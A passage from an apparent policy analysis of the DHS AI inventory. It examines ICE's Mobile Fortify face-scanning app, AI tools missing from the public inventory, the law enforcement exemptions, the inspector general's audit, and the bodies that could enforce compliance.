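In the copy on Tech Policy Press's tracker, ICE answers the question about operator training by saying it is still developing *monitoring* protocols. This is probably a copying error, because MeriTalk quotes DHS as working to establish "sufficient and periodic training for operators". Either way, officers had been using the app for eight months before ICE finished setting up their training.

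In the June 2026 update, ICE called its monitoring protocols for the app "sufficient" but, as EconoTimes noted, gave no results. Such results might include how often the app returned the wrong name or how many citizens officers detained after a scan.

The start date, the high-impact label and ICE's account of who is responsible for the matching software did not change. ICE says it does not own the models and did not train, test or evaluate them, and it refers readers to CBP's separate entry for details.

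It makes sense for CBP to test the models it runs, but M-25-21 requires tests that reflect how an agency will really use a tool. ICE uses this one in much worse conditions than at an airport, where the traveler stops, faces a fixed camera and hands over a document. On the street, the officer holds a phone and the person may be moving, badly lit or unwilling. In one Chicago-area stop in October 2025, an agent photographed a driver with a cell phone and asked him to take off his hat so the agent could "run" his information, according to the State of Illinois' complaint in *Illinois v Trump Administration* (2026).

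ICE could measure errors under those conditions without access to the models. It could have officers scan volunteers whose identities it already knows, including some who are not in the database, and count the wrong results. The testing that ICE listed as in progress in January may have been like this, but ICE did not describe it, and the entry doesn't show whether anyone has tested the app on the street.

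Readers could also easily misunderstand ICE's answer of "none" for demographic variables, which means that the system does not take a person's race or sex as an input. The app may still work less well for some groups, since a photo of a face carries much of that information anyway. In September 2025, nine Democratic senators warned ICE that such technology is often biased and inaccurate, particularly for people of color. The June update could have included error rates for different groups, but OMB no longer explicitly requires agencies to check for such disparities.

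### How often is the app wrong?

DHS has not published an error rate for Mobile Fortify. HSToday, a homeland security news site, describes CBP's face matching at airports as "more than 98% accurate". At the airport, a CBP officer looks up the traveler's document, and the software compares a new photo with the passport or visa photo on file. That figure is for verification in good conditions, so Mobile Fortify's searches on the street are probably less accurate.

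Even a small error rate would affect many people. WIRED reported that ICE had used the app in the field 100,000 times by early February 2026, or nearly 400 times a day since launch. If 98 percent of those scans had worked, 2,000 would have failed, including scans of people the app failed to find and people it mistook for someone else. Mistaking someone for another person is usually more dangerous for the person scanned, but a single accuracy figure does not separate the two kinds of error.

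The best-documented mistake happened in Oregon in 2025. Officers scanned a woman they had detained in an immigration raid, and the app gave them two different names, both wrong. 404 Media learned this from a CBP official's testimony. The error is hard to reconcile with ICE's claim that results are definitive. EPIC cites a report of another case, in which ICE mistakenly decided that a US citizen "could be deported based on biometric confirmation of his identity".

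Two known errors in 100,000 scans don't show how often the app fails. Some people may never learn that a scan went wrong, and officers may catch other mistakes within minutes and let the person go. DHS is in a much better position to count these errors. It could compare each match with the identity that officers or a court later confirmed, then publish the totals without naming anyone or explaining how to fool the software.

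DHS says the app saves time because officers would otherwise have to search several separate systems. ICE expects faster identification to help with immigration enforcement, criminal investigations and the protection of victims. A correct match could also help the person being scanned, because an officer who quickly confirms that someone is a citizen has less reason to hold them. These benefits are plausible, but ICE gives no figures for them, such as how long a scan takes or how often it clears someone.

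### What other documents reveal

According to the privacy threshold analysis, ICE does not give people a chance to decline a scan. Officers may use the app on anyone, "regardless of citizenship or immigration status", and can also scan a person's associates. The government keeps the photos and fingerprints for 15 years, even if they match nobody in its records.

DHS also collects location data through the app, according to Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper-thin oversight*. ICE describes the app as capturing only faces, fingerprints and documents. The article adds that DHS policy calls for a full privacy impact assessment when a mobile app collects biometric and location data, but that the department treated the short analysis as enough to deploy this one. ICE's January entry has no link to a full assessment.

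DHS would struggle to argue that these facts are too sensitive for the inventory, because it released them under the Freedom of Information Act.

However, the inventory disclosed more than DHS had before. When 404 Media asked about face scanning in October 2025, the department replied that it was "not going to confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods". CBP confirmed that its agents used the app. Three months later, both agencies had listed it in the inventory, with its vendor and start date.

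The entry is less helpful about where the data goes next. Biometric Update noted that CBP's matching systems also serve airports, border crossings and trusted traveler programs, which give approved travelers faster screening, and complained that no single entry shows how these systems connect. It also suspected that CBP may use street scans, including those of citizens, to tune its software. It inferred this from other inventory entries that describe systems for refining face matching, and DHS has not confirmed it.

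Local police may soon use the same technology. *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported that ICE plans to give a face-scanning app to potentially more than a thousand state and local agencies with 287(g) agreements, which let their officers carry out some immigration enforcement. Biometric Update wrote that this app was probably Mobile Fortify under another name. CBP already had a similar app for local police, Mobile Identify, which displays an instruction either to contact ICE or to let the person go. Someone scanned by a sheriff's deputy can't tell from ICE's inventory entry whether it describes the app the deputy used.

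### Letters, bills and lawsuits

Members of Congress have mostly pressed for ICE to stop using the app. The nine senators urged Todd Lyons, ICE's acting director, to end its use and asked about the policies and procedures that govern it. Edward Markey and three other senators later wrote again, according to Biometric Update's topic page on *Mobile Fortify*.

Democrats have introduced bills in both chambers. The House bill's sponsors call the app "unproven" in a fact sheet from House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Realigning Mobile Phone Biometrics for American Privacy Protection Act*. The Senate bill goes beyond this app and would bar ICE and CBP from using facial recognition. Two House members, Delia Ramirez and Hank Johnson, also held a shadow hearing on ICE's technology on 15 July 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Technology Expands ICE’s Capacity for Abuse* (2026). A shadow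 hearing is unofficial and lacks a committee's power to compel witnesses.

Illinois and Chicago sued DHS on 12 January 2026, about two weeks before the inventory came out. Face scanning is one part of a much broader case about immigration enforcement around Chicago. They argue that the "indiscriminate" use of Mobile Fortify exceeds the authority Congress gave DHS and is "arbitrary and capricious", the legal standard for an agency decision without adequate reasons. They also cite Illinois's strong protections for biometric data, partly to show that the scans injure the state. A fuller inventory entry would not settle whether DHS may use the app this way.

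DHS moved to dismiss the case in March. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security* (2026) lists the case as ongoing, and its docket shows that Judge Sara Ellis scheduled her ruling on the motion for 30 July 2026. If the case goes ahead, the plaintiffs could obtain internal records about the app, but the public may not see everything they find because Ellis signed a confidentiality order in June.

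The ACLU has brought another broad case over stops and arrests in Minnesota, alleging racial profiling and citing the use of facial recognition, Tech Policy Press reported. In July 2026, three people who had observed immigration enforcement sued, alleging that DHS illegally recorded them and then revoked their trusted traveler status, according to Raw Story's *Trump DHS accused of scanning peaceful protesters' faces* (2026). The allegation is technically plausible because Mobile Fortify sends photos to the CBP systems that also handle trusted travelers, but this doesn't prove that the app played any part in what happened to the three observers.

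### What could someone scanned on the street find out?

The table lists questions a person might have after an officer scans her face, and shows whether OMB requires ICE to answer each one in the inventory.

| Question | Answer in ICE's entry | Does OMB require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the matching software? | NEC, through CBP | Yes |
| When did ICE start using the app? | 20 May 2025 | Yes |
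| What can the officer capture? | Face, fingerprints and identity documents | Yes |
| What harm could the app cause? | Not yet identified in January | Yes |
| Can I contest a match? | Process unfinished in January | Yes, but not instructions |
| How often is the app wrong? | None | No |
| How many photos did it search? | None | No |
| How long will DHS keep my photo? | None | No |
| Could I have refused? | None | No |
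| Did the officer use this app on me? | None | No |

On the first three, ICE gave the public what the rules require. Its weakest answer in January was about harm. ICE could have named the obvious risk of a wrongful detention without waiting for a formal assessment, just as it acknowledged the risks of a wrong Hurricane Score.

The last five would probably help her most, but OMB's rules allow DHS to leave them out of the inventory. Critics who want the inventory to include error rates are asking for a new requirement. They have a better legal argument about retention and consent, because those belong in a privacy impact assessment, which federal law and DHS's own policy may require regardless of OMB's inventory rules.

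The final question is the hardest for her to answer. Tech Policy Press counted at least 23 entries that involve facial recognition or related biometric identification, so even if she knows an officer photographed her, she can't tell from that which tool he used, or whether he used one at all. M-25-21 does not require ICE to tell her. Her best option may be to file a records request. The entry is of some use for this because it names the systems behind the app, TVSI and ATS-C, so her lawyer can ask for records from those systems specifically.

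## Which AI uses are missing from the public inventory?

When DHS leaves a tool off the public inventory, lawyers have no entry to use in requesting records about it. DHS can lawfully omit a tool for several reasons, so a missing entry doesn't by itself show a violation. To judge whether an omission is lawful, an outsider has to know whether the tool uses AI, when the agency began buying or using it, and whether an exemption covers it.

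### What DHS may leave out

OMB exempts AI that is part of a national security system or that an agency uses within the Intelligence Community, a defined group of federal agencies and offices. That group includes two parts of DHS, the Office of Intelligence and Analysis and the Coast Guard's intelligence arm. It does not include ICE, even though ICE's investigative division, Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), has an Office of Intelligence. "National security system" is a legal term that mostly covers military, intelligence and classified systems, so it would be hard to apply to an ordinary ICE app for finding people to deport.

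Agencies may omit basic and applied research from the inventory unless they are developing a particular application for their own use or have an approved agreement to put the AI into operation. They must also list research AI that already controls or significantly influences decisions about individuals. For example, DHS could leave out a general study of how well software recognizes people by their walk, but it would have to list such software if CBP were building it for its checkpoints.

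Agencies can report common office software in bulk. DHS did something similar in 2024, when it left out products such as spam filters and listed its staff's use of commercial chatbots as a single entry, according to Hysen.

DHS can also leave out software that is not AI. Hysen gave this reason for excluding ICE's detention tool, the Risk Classification Assessment. Paromita Shah, the head of the legal group Just Futures Law, called the tool "seemingly AI-powered" in *Five Findings from an Analysis* (2025). Outsiders can't easily settle this kind of dispute, because a recommendation on an officer's screen looks the same whether it comes from a trained model or a fixed formula.

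Shah also found that DHS had labeled some uses "retired" when it had only decided that they were not AI. That label could mislead readers more than a missing entry would, because it implies that DHS had stopped using the tool.

### The law enforcement exemption

The most important exception for ICE and CBP covers sensitive law enforcement information. OMB lets agencies withhold a use if publishing it would conflict with the law or government-wide policy, and cites the Freedom of Information Act's exemptions as an example.

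That Act gives anyone the right to request federal records, subject to nine exemptions. Exemption 7 covers records an agency compiled for law enforcement, but only if releasing them would risk one of six kinds of harm, such as interfering with a case, exposing an informant or endangering someone's life. The harm most relevant to AI is the disclosure of investigative "techniques and procedures". Courts disagree about whether an agency must also show that disclosing a technique would help people evade the law. Courts generally don't protect techniques the public already knows about.

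DHS has an interest in this exemption. ICE has tools that let its staff stay anonymous online and approach people undercover, according to a 404 Media report quoted in Techdirt's *404 Media Scores Leaked Document Detailing The Dozens Of Surveillance Tools* (2026). A suspect who knew which software ICE used to run fake accounts might learn to recognize those accounts, so even the tool's name could be worth keeping secret. This argument is much weaker for a tool whose vendor and price ICE has posted on a public contracting website.

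OMB limits what agencies can withhold. If only some details of a use are exempt, the agency must leave out those details and publish the rest. DHS could keep secret how a tool picks out suspicious travelers, for example, while still naming the vendor and reporting whether travelers can appeal. It can't withhold a use just because the public never interacts with it, or to conceal inefficiency, errors or violations of law, or to avoid embarrassment. The label "law enforcement sensitive" isn't an exemption in itself either. Agencies use it to control who handles a document, but they still need a legal reason to refuse disclosure.

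DHS says its inventory covers "unclassified and non-sensitive AI use cases", according to the *Glossary* on the website that republishes its data. If DHS applied that wording literally, it would withhold more than OMB allows, because plenty of sensitive information isn't exempt from disclosure. But the phrase may just be left over from the 2020 executive order, which used nearly the same words.

Some evidence supports the innocent explanation. In early 2024 DHS reviewed the sensitive uses it had been keeping off the list and decided that it could disclose something about every use the rules covered. In December 2024 Hysen wrote that all of them now appeared in the public inventory. This shows that DHS can usually acknowledge a sensitive tool without describing it in full, and DHS would need a good reason to go back to withholding whole entries.

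It is unclear whether DHS has withheld any AI uses from its public inventory. OMB should know the number, because agencies identify withheld uses on the reporting form, but the public doesn't. The current rules require agencies to publish totals only for withheld uses with waivers.

The Justice Department listed 315 AI uses for 2025 and at least acknowledged that it had withheld some information because of "recognized information sharing restrictions", according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. DHS could publish a similar note, or even a count of the uses it withheld, without revealing anything useful to smugglers.

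### The inspector general's audit

The best evidence of unexplained omissions is the DHS inspector general's audit of the department's AI governance, published in early 2025. The auditors found 66 uses in the department's internal inventory that were missing from the public one without formal justification, EconoTimes reported. One was ICE's facial recognition system, according to Nextgov, which describes the 66 as "initially omitted". That wording suggests DHS later listed at least some of them.

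Some of the 66 may have qualified for an exemption. But if DHS had no written reason for leaving them out, neither the auditors nor anyone else could check which ones did. The department's records would not distinguish a tool that ICE withheld to protect an investigation from one that somebody forgot to list.

The auditors reviewed DHS's AI strategy, policies, and privacy and civil rights oversight as well as its inventory. They concluded that DHS and its components lacked a "formalized process to identify, review, and validate" the inventory data they reported, as quoted in Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*. DHS also had little evidence to support its view that its AI uses were consistent with federal requirements. Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts* adds that DHS documented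 13 uses at least a year late. Because the inventory is annual, a tool documented that late can miss an entire edition.

Oversight was also weak at the offices that might have caught these problems. The privacy office had no formal way to decide which programs to review first or ensure that it finished the reviews. An internal check in 2024 found several unfinished reviews, including some of generative AI tools. The civil rights office had only a draft framework for assessing AI risks. The auditors attributed the weak oversight to a lack of resources.

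The auditors also credited DHS with appointing a chief AI officer, issuing AI policies and setting up working groups. DHS agreed with all 20 of their recommendations, according to ExecutiveGov's *Audit Flags DHS for Insufficient Governance of AI Use*. The recommendation most relevant to missing entries was for components to use the department's process to "identify, assess and track AI use cases", according to Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025). Others covered the accuracy of data in AI programs, staff training, and tracking of privacy reviews.

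It is unclear whether the inspector general has closed any of the 20 recommendations. At least one probably became harder to carry out. The auditors wanted the civil rights office to finish its framework and have enough resources for continuing oversight, but DHS had "gutted" that office by April 2025, according to Shah.

The audit is weaker evidence about the January 2026 inventory than about earlier ones, because DHS had already reviewed its undisclosed uses in 2024 and may have fixed many of the 66 omissions before the audit came out. Advocacy groups sued for records that revealed unlisted AI tools at ICE, but those records also predate the longer list DHS published in December 2024. The clearest unexplained gap in the 2026 inventory is AskTSA, the customer service tool whose entry DHS deleted.

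### Leaks, contracts and plans

Four reports from the second half of 2026 describe other technology that ICE uses or plans to use. None proves that DHS illegally left anything out of its inventory, although the leaked list raises questions that DHS should be able to answer.

| Technology | In the inventory? | Uses AI? | Did DHS have to list it yet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115 systems on a leaked ICE list | Some | Some | Yes, if it used AI and ICE still had it in 2025 |
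| Thomson Reuters monitoring service | Unclear | Unclear | Probably not |
| Stella, a planned AI platform | Yes, under another name | Yes | Yes |
| 12 deployed AI applications | Unclear | Yes | Depends on when ICE began buying or developing each one |

### The leaked list

In July 2026, 404 Media's *Leaked Document Shows the Surveillance Tech at ICE's Fingertips* revealed an internal guide to the surveillance tools available across ICE. HSI's Office of Intelligence produced the 12-page document in May 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Leaked ICE inventory maps sprawling surveillance and analytics ecosystem*. It lists 115 systems in 11 categories, with a short description of each and instructions for requesting access. DHS responded that ICE, like other law enforcement agencies, uses technology to investigate crime.

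Many of the 115 systems on the leaked list seem to be databases rather than AI, so subtracting ICE's 51 entries in the January 2026 inventory does not show that 64 AI tools are missing. One of the systems holds insurance claims, and another has more than a billion records of airline travel. ICE itself counted about 42 AI tools in January 2026, according to the lawsuit records, so even if all of them were on the leaked list, ICE did not consider the other 73 or so systems to be AI.

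Some of the most intrusive tools may never belong in the inventory. Locate X lets an investigator draw a boundary around an address and use commercial data to find the mobile phones that were inside it. That could reveal who visited a clinic or a church. But searching stored locations doesn't necessarily require AI, so ICE could leave Locate X out of the inventory and still follow OMB's rules.

Other systems on the list do use AI. Traffic Jam, which tracks online sex advertisements, uses machine learning and facial information to identify people and groups, according to the document. If ICE still used it in 2025, DHS had to list it or have a legal reason to withhold it. The inventory does cover some tools from RAVEn, ICE's in-house analysis system. One of them, which Hysen discussed in 2024, is a video tool that crops faces from evidence so investigators can search for them in federal databases.

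Clearview AI is probably the best test case. The company's facial recognition service searches photos collected from the internet, and the leaked list shows that an ICE unit controlled the licenses. HSI signed a new contract in September 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported ICE contracts with Clearview AI for facial recognition technology*, so ICE had the service during the year the inventory covers. Searching for suspects' faces is not one of the common uses that agencies can report in bulk.

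ICE would also struggle to argue that its use of Clearview is secret, since the contract is public and the inventory lists a CBP pilot of the company's technology, as FedScoop reported. But ICE may well have listed Clearview. Nextgov found three ICE facial recognition services in the January inventory that save investigators from "manually searching for images" online, which fits Clearview. Comparing those entries with ICE's contracts would show whether one of them is Clearview.

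It is less clear whether license plate databases belong in the inventory. One system on the leaked list, LEARN, compiles records from automated plate readers. The cameras' software may use AI to turn a photo into a plate number, but ICE then searches ordinary text. DHS could argue that any AI processing ends before ICE searches the records. But OMB's guidance supports disclosure, because it covers AI in outside companies' products and tells agencies to include a use when they are unsure.

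The leaked list dates from May 2024, which limits what readers can conclude from it. ICE may have dropped some of the tools since then, and it has certainly added others, such as ELITE and Mobile Fortify, which are in the January 2026 inventory but not on the leaked list.

ImmigrationOS, another Palantir product, is also too new to be on the leaked list. It is meant to help ICE prioritize cases and track people through the enforcement process. It was not among the three Palantir uses FedScoop described in January, which were ELITE, tip processing and coding assistance. If ImmigrationOS uses a trained model to decide whom ICE should pursue first, DHS had to list it even while Palantir was still building it, unless an exemption applied. DHS did not have to list it if it only organizes case files by fixed rules.

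### The Thomson Reuters contract

In September 2026 ICE awarded Thomson Reuters Special Services a $125 million contract for a service that can monitor a million people. ICE wants the service to identify potential crime and fraud before they happen, Lindsey Wilkinson reported in *ICE awards contested, controversial surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters* (2026). When ICE was looking for a supplier in 2025, it wanted data that included court records, social media posts, international travel and people's locations.

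It is unclear whether the service uses AI. *ICE's $125M Thomson Reuters deal adds data layer to identity targeting systems* (Kimery, 2026) describes the contract as a "data and analytics" deal. That phrase could mean a model that predicts who will commit a crime or a simple alert when someone's name appears in a court record. DHS declined to discuss safeguards against misuse, telling Wilkinson it would not comment on "law enforcement sensitive methods".

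Even if the service uses AI, DHS probably did not have to list it before the next annual inventory. OMB requires agencies to list AI that they are still acquiring, but does not specify when an acquisition begins. ICE asked companies for information in 2025 and received more than 50 responses. In July 2026 it announced that it would buy from Thomson Reuters without competition, then withdrew that plan in August. ICE made the award in September, after DHS had posted its revised inventory in July. OMB only encourages agencies to update their inventories between annual editions.

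If the finished service uses AI to score people on how likely they are to commit crimes, that use is presumed high-impact under M-25-21, even if the software runs on Thomson Reuters' computers. DHS would then have to apply the safeguards or justify an exemption.

CACI, a defense technology company, provided a similar service from September 2020 to March 2025, with about $106 million in funding. That service also had to be able to monitor a million people. If it used AI, DHS should have listed it while ICE was using it, unless an exemption applied. Contract documents that Democracy Forward obtained through a records request describe "continuous monitoring" and alerts, which are possible with or without AI.

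### Stella

An outsider could easily mistake a listed tool for a missing one if the inventory lists it under a different name. ICE calls its planned AI platform STELLA, short for Secure Technology Environment for Large Language Agents, but the inventory calls it the "ICE Enterprise AI Assistant". Wilkinson reported in *ICE plans AI assistant to have role in use case development* (2026) that FedScoop learned the two were the same from ICE's answer to a records request.

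ICE developers will use Stella to build and test tools based on large language models. DHS listed Stella while it was still in development, as required, and still labeled it pre-deployment in the version posted in July. ICE had expected a first release that summer, and comments by its chief information officer in January suggested that Stella was already part of efforts to automate some of the agency's work. ICE did not respond when FedScoop asked about Stella's status, so it is unclear whether the label is out of date.

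Wilkinson's article also shows that a records request doesn't always produce the missing information. ICE did not disclose Stella's error rates, the outside companies involved or the data it used. It said the information "is still being written" and that it had not settled on the models.

A bigger problem may come later, because one entry for a platform could hide many different uses. Stella could run both a tool that summarizes training manuals and a tool that suggests whom to investigate, with very different risks. OMB defines a use case by its purpose, so DHS would need to list the investigation tool separately. ICE told FedScoop that it may update the entry or add new ones as its developers start using the platform.

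### The 12 deployed applications

*ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands* (Kimery, October 2026) reported that ICE had deployed 12 AI applications as part of a project to connect data across its divisions. The number alone doesn't show that any are missing from the inventory, because all 12 could be among the 51 entries ICE already had in January, perhaps under different names. DHS also sometimes merges similar tools into one entry, as it did in 2024 with two systems for detecting unusual activity on computer networks.

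If ICE was developing or buying an application when DHS compiled the January inventory, DHS should have listed it. If ICE only started work on it in the summer of 2026, DHS can wait until the next annual inventory. ICE could show whether each application is listed by publishing its inventory number, since every listed use has one.

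## Who can make DHS and ICE comply?

OMB has the most direct authority over the DHS inventory. It wrote the rules, and under M-25-21 DHS must be ready to show how it applied the safeguards to each high-impact tool, either in a periodic review or whenever OMB asks. OMB can also demand the written reasoning behind any determination. With those records, OMB could find out whether ICE kept an untested tool running after 3 April 2026, which outsiders can't tell from the inventory.

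M-25-21 binds agencies, as Friedler and Selbst explain, but it names no penalty for breaking the rules other than having to stop using a tool. OMB's leverage comes mostly from its position in the White House. Part of OMB handles agency budgets, so it could raise missing safeguards when DHS requests money for more AI.

There is no public sign that OMB has used these powers against DHS. In April 2026 it published its combined list of the 2025 inventories, and Eric Ueland, its deputy director for management, discussed the results at an industry event. The remarks FedScoop quoted were about adoption: Ueland said that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, and that he was relieved the government could use new technology as it came out. OMB may have pressed DHS in private, which could be why DHS revised its inventory.

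OMB also has mixed incentives, because M-25-21 tells agencies to adopt AI faster and remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements". Other parts of the administration are interpreting the safeguards narrowly. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, issued a memo on AI in hiring. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that the memo advised that tools that help evaluate applicants are probably not high-impact. That may be right for software that checks whether an application is complete, but M-25-21 presumes that screening applicants is high-impact. An agency with a résumé scorer like the one ICE retired could cite the OPM memo to avoid testing it.

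### Is DHS unusual?

DHS was one of several large agencies that had not posted an updated inventory when FedScoop checked in April 2026.

| Agency | Updated inventory by mid-April? | High-impact uses |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Yes | Answered all nine risk questions for 90 deployed uses |
| Labor | Yes | Listed one, and said it had paused or ended any use that fell short |
| State | Yes | Gave no information about appeals for its two remaining uses |
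| NASA | Yes | Had not finished monitoring plans or independent review for its only one |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Yes | Had not met all the requirements for its one deployed use |
| Energy | Yes | Removed the label from both of its deployed uses |
| Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | No | Did not respond |
| DHS | No (posted in July) | Did not respond |

These delays matter more at agencies with many high-impact uses. Health and Human Services has the longest inventory in the government but labels very few of its uses high-impact. Veterans Affairs has the most high-impact uses, followed by Justice and DHS, and of those three only Veterans Affairs had posted an update. It answered the risk questions for 90 uses, while DHS had 55 high-impact entries in total, so workload doesn't explain the DHS delay very well, though a partial shutdown explains some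 of it.

The Justice Department is probably the fairest comparison because it also does a lot of law enforcement, and it was just as late in April. DHS therefore looks less like an outlier, but it is not reassuring that both departments were behind on tools that can affect whether someone loses their liberty.

An agency can also publish its inventory on time but include little useful information. Friedler told FedScoop that Veterans Affairs had published less in its 2025 inventory than the year before about how it protects veterans from inappropriate uses of AI. She said the omission gave her "a lot less confidence" that the department was taking the same care.

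The Small Business Administration reported no high-impact uses. In September 2026, its inspector general told it to classify such uses better, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). Inspectors general can read internal files and interview staff, so they can check classifications that OMB might accept without investigating. But inspectors general and GAO can only recommend changes, and GAO's 2023 recommendation on the DHS inventory was still open almost two years later.

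### The chief AI officer's two jobs

Inside DHS, the chief AI officer has most of the responsibility. Vought tells this official to promote AI across the agency and to oversee compliance with the rules. The officer also maintains the inventory, sets up the process for deciding which uses are high-impact, and can excuse a tool from the safeguards. An officer who wants ICE to start using an app quickly therefore also decides whether the app can skip a test.

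Combining the jobs has some advantages. Someone who works closely with the tools is more likely to notice when one is failing, and has the standing to get it switched off. Hysen had both jobs in 2024 when he ordered CBP to apply all the safeguards to its surveillance towers, even though he had exempted them. But the rules did not require him to do that, and a successor could make the opposite choice.

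M-25-21 provides two internal checks: an independent review of each impact assessment, and an AI governance board, which every large agency must have. An official at about the level of deputy secretary chairs the board, the chief AI officer is vice-chair, and the members include officials responsible for privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. These checks could work well if a department's leaders care about the safeguards, but everyone involved ultimately reports to the same secretary.

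### Directive 139-08

DHS's own AI policy, Directive 139-08, is stricter than OMB's rules in one important respect. FedScoop reported that Randolph Alles, the undersecretary for management, signed the original in January 2025, days before Trump took office, and that it replaced a 2023 policy statement from Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas. A revised version took effect in September 2026.

The directive bans DHS from using AI for improper "large-scale monitoring, surveillance, or tracking of individuals", or to make improper predictions about people's emotions or future behavior. The revision kept this ban almost unchanged, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). The ban goes further than M-25-21, which generally lets agencies use risky AI if they apply the safeguards. But because the ban covers only "improper" uses, DHS can argue that a particular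 surveillance program is proper.

The revision also added a clause that lets the chief AI officer waive any requirement in the directive, including the ban. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology said a rule with "its own off switch is not a rule". He objected that the privacy and civil rights offices don't get to review waivers independently, that DHS doesn't have to tell Congress or the public about them, and that they never expire.

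A waiver must be "consistent with law, regulation, and government-wide policy". OMB's rules are government-wide policy, so this limit should prevent the chief AI officer from using the new clause to leave a tool off the inventory or to skip a safeguard without meeting OMB's conditions for a waiver.

Levinson-Waldman, who directs the Brennan Center's Liberty and National Security program, thinks the limit will do little. She called the clause "a loophole big enough to drive a truck through" and predicted that any competent chief AI officer could explain away a conflict with other policies. Her objection is strongest for the surveillance ban, because the ban is DHS's own rule and waiving it might not conflict with any OMB policy. The public also might not learn of such a waiver, whereas OMB requires agencies to publish a summary of each waiver from its own safeguards.

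ICE's new contract with Thomson Reuters, for a service that can monitor a million people, could test the clause. An ICE spokesperson told FedScoop that if the company uses AI for the contract, ICE's information office will check that use against the directive. (The spokesperson said "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for AI.) Even if the office found that the ban applied, the chief AI officer could waive it.

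The revision also narrowed the chief privacy officer's role from ensuring that AI "does not erode" privacy protections to ensuring that it "complies" with them. An app for scanning faces on the street might comply with every existing privacy rule and still leave people with much less privacy than before.

The directive now instructs DHS to release AI code in a public repository, which Bowman said could be "a real transparency gain if DHS follows through". The gain would probably be small for ICE's best-known tools, because they depend on products from Palantir and NEC, and M-25-21 lets agencies keep code private when a contract requires it. Bowman also worried that components would reuse a model for a purpose nobody had reviewed.

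### The privacy and civil rights offices

The offices best placed to challenge the chief AI officer have weakened since 2025. In February 2026, Tech Policy Press described the DHS civil rights office as "severely diminished". That matters for AI because DHS relied on this office to show that its tools complied with civil rights protections, as Shah found in her analysis of the 2024 inventory.

The privacy office's output fell from about 65 privacy impact assessments a year under Callahan, a former chief privacy officer, to the one she counted in the past year. A staff shortage or a decision to publish fewer assessments could explain the drop. Either way, the public now gets fewer of these assessments, which are among the few documents that describe DHS tools in more detail than the inventory does.

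### Congress

Members of Congress have been asking DHS about its inventory for years. In a December 2024 letter published by Rep. Grijalva's office (2024), they asked whether and when DHS would disclose a full inventory, and whether it would justify any omissions. They also asked why DHS had removed programs from its website and then restored them without explanation. MediaPost's *Senators Probe DHS 'Surveillance Technology'* describes another letter, from January 2026, about the personal data DHS was collecting. University of Michigan STPP (2026), a technology policy program, concluded in a June brief that such letters and bills had achieved little.

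That is partly because Democrats, who have led most of these efforts, were in the minority. Representatives Ramirez and Johnson, for example, could hold only a shadow hearing on ICE's technology in July 2026. If Democrats win either chamber in the November midterms, they will chair its committees from January 2027. Those committees could hold official hearings and subpoena the test records, impact assessments and pilot certifications that DHS has not released. This is probably the quickest way to find out whether DHS met the April deadline, because it doesn't require a new law. DHS could still resist a subpoena, and such disputes can take years.

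Changing the law would be harder, since Trump could veto a bill. Bills that have not passed also lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so sponsors would have to reintroduce the face-scanning bills and Lieu's *American Leadership in AI Act*, a broad bill from April 2026 with provisions on agency AI officers and GAO reports. Several committees would have to consider Lieu's bill, according to the House's official copy.

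Congress can also attach conditions to DHS's annual funding. But the senators who wrote to DHS in January noted that a 2025 law gave the department $165 billion on top of its usual budget. That extra money makes the threat of withholding annual funding less effective.

### Can anyone sue over an inventory?

Public records lawsuits have revealed the most so far about what the inventory left out. Lawfare reported that a suit by Just Futures Law, Pangea Legal Services and Mijente exposed AI tools that ICE hadn't listed. Such suits can get documents released, but they can't force DHS to correct an inventory entry.

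A suit over the inventory itself would be difficult. In a footnote to M-25-21, Vought writes that the memo "does not create rights or obligations for the public", so a person can't simply sue DHS for breaking it. The statute offers a plaintiff a little more, but the U.S. Code places the duty on the director of OMB, who "shall require the head of each agency" to prepare an inventory and make it public. The director has done that, and much of what critics say is missing is required by OMB's instructions but not spelled out in the statute.

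A plaintiff could sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts order an agency to do something the law clearly requires, but would first have to show that the missing information had harmed them. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected such claims of harm in 2017 and 2019, when the privacy group EPIC sued over privacy impact assessments that agencies had not published. The court held that Congress required those assessments to protect the people whose data the government collects, and that EPIC could not sue just because it wanted the information. A suit over an inventory might do better, because publishing the list is a central purpose of the inventory law, but the 2019 ruling in particular would be a serious obstacle.

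People whom DHS has arrested or scanned have a clearer injury. They can challenge what an officer did to them, as the plaintiffs in the Mobile Fortify cases are trying to do, and a court may order DHS to hand over records during the case. But ICE might not comply with an order. In January, a judge listed 96 orders that ICE had violated.

### When does the duty to publish expire?

The statutory duty is temporary. Congress told OMB to start requiring inventories within 60 days of the Act becoming law on 23 December 2022 "and continuously thereafter for a period of 5 years". The duty ends on 23 December 2027 if the five years began when the Act became law, or on 21 February 2028 if they began at the end of the 60 days. The difference could matter for the 2027 inventory if OMB again sets a deadline in late January, which would fall between the two dates.

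Agencies would still have to publish inventories after that, because M-25-21 requires one at least once a year and sets no end date. So does Trump's 2020 executive order. But a future OMB director could drop the requirement from the memo, and a president could revoke the order, both without asking Congress.

Agencies must also post a plan every two years until 2036 explaining how they will follow OMB's AI rules. These plans describe procedures and wouldn't replace a list of tools. In the 2025 plans, most agencies said they used OMB's definition of high-impact AI, but FedScoop found they differed in how carefully they decided which uses met it.

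The next test of compliance is the 2026 inventory, which should be due by about the end of January 2027, since DHS published the last annual edition on 28 January 2026. OMB does not appear to have published instructions for the 2026 inventory, though agencies may already have them. OMB set its first deadlines for the 2025 inventory in internal guidance that FedScoop obtained.

### What would fix the gaps, and what would it cost?

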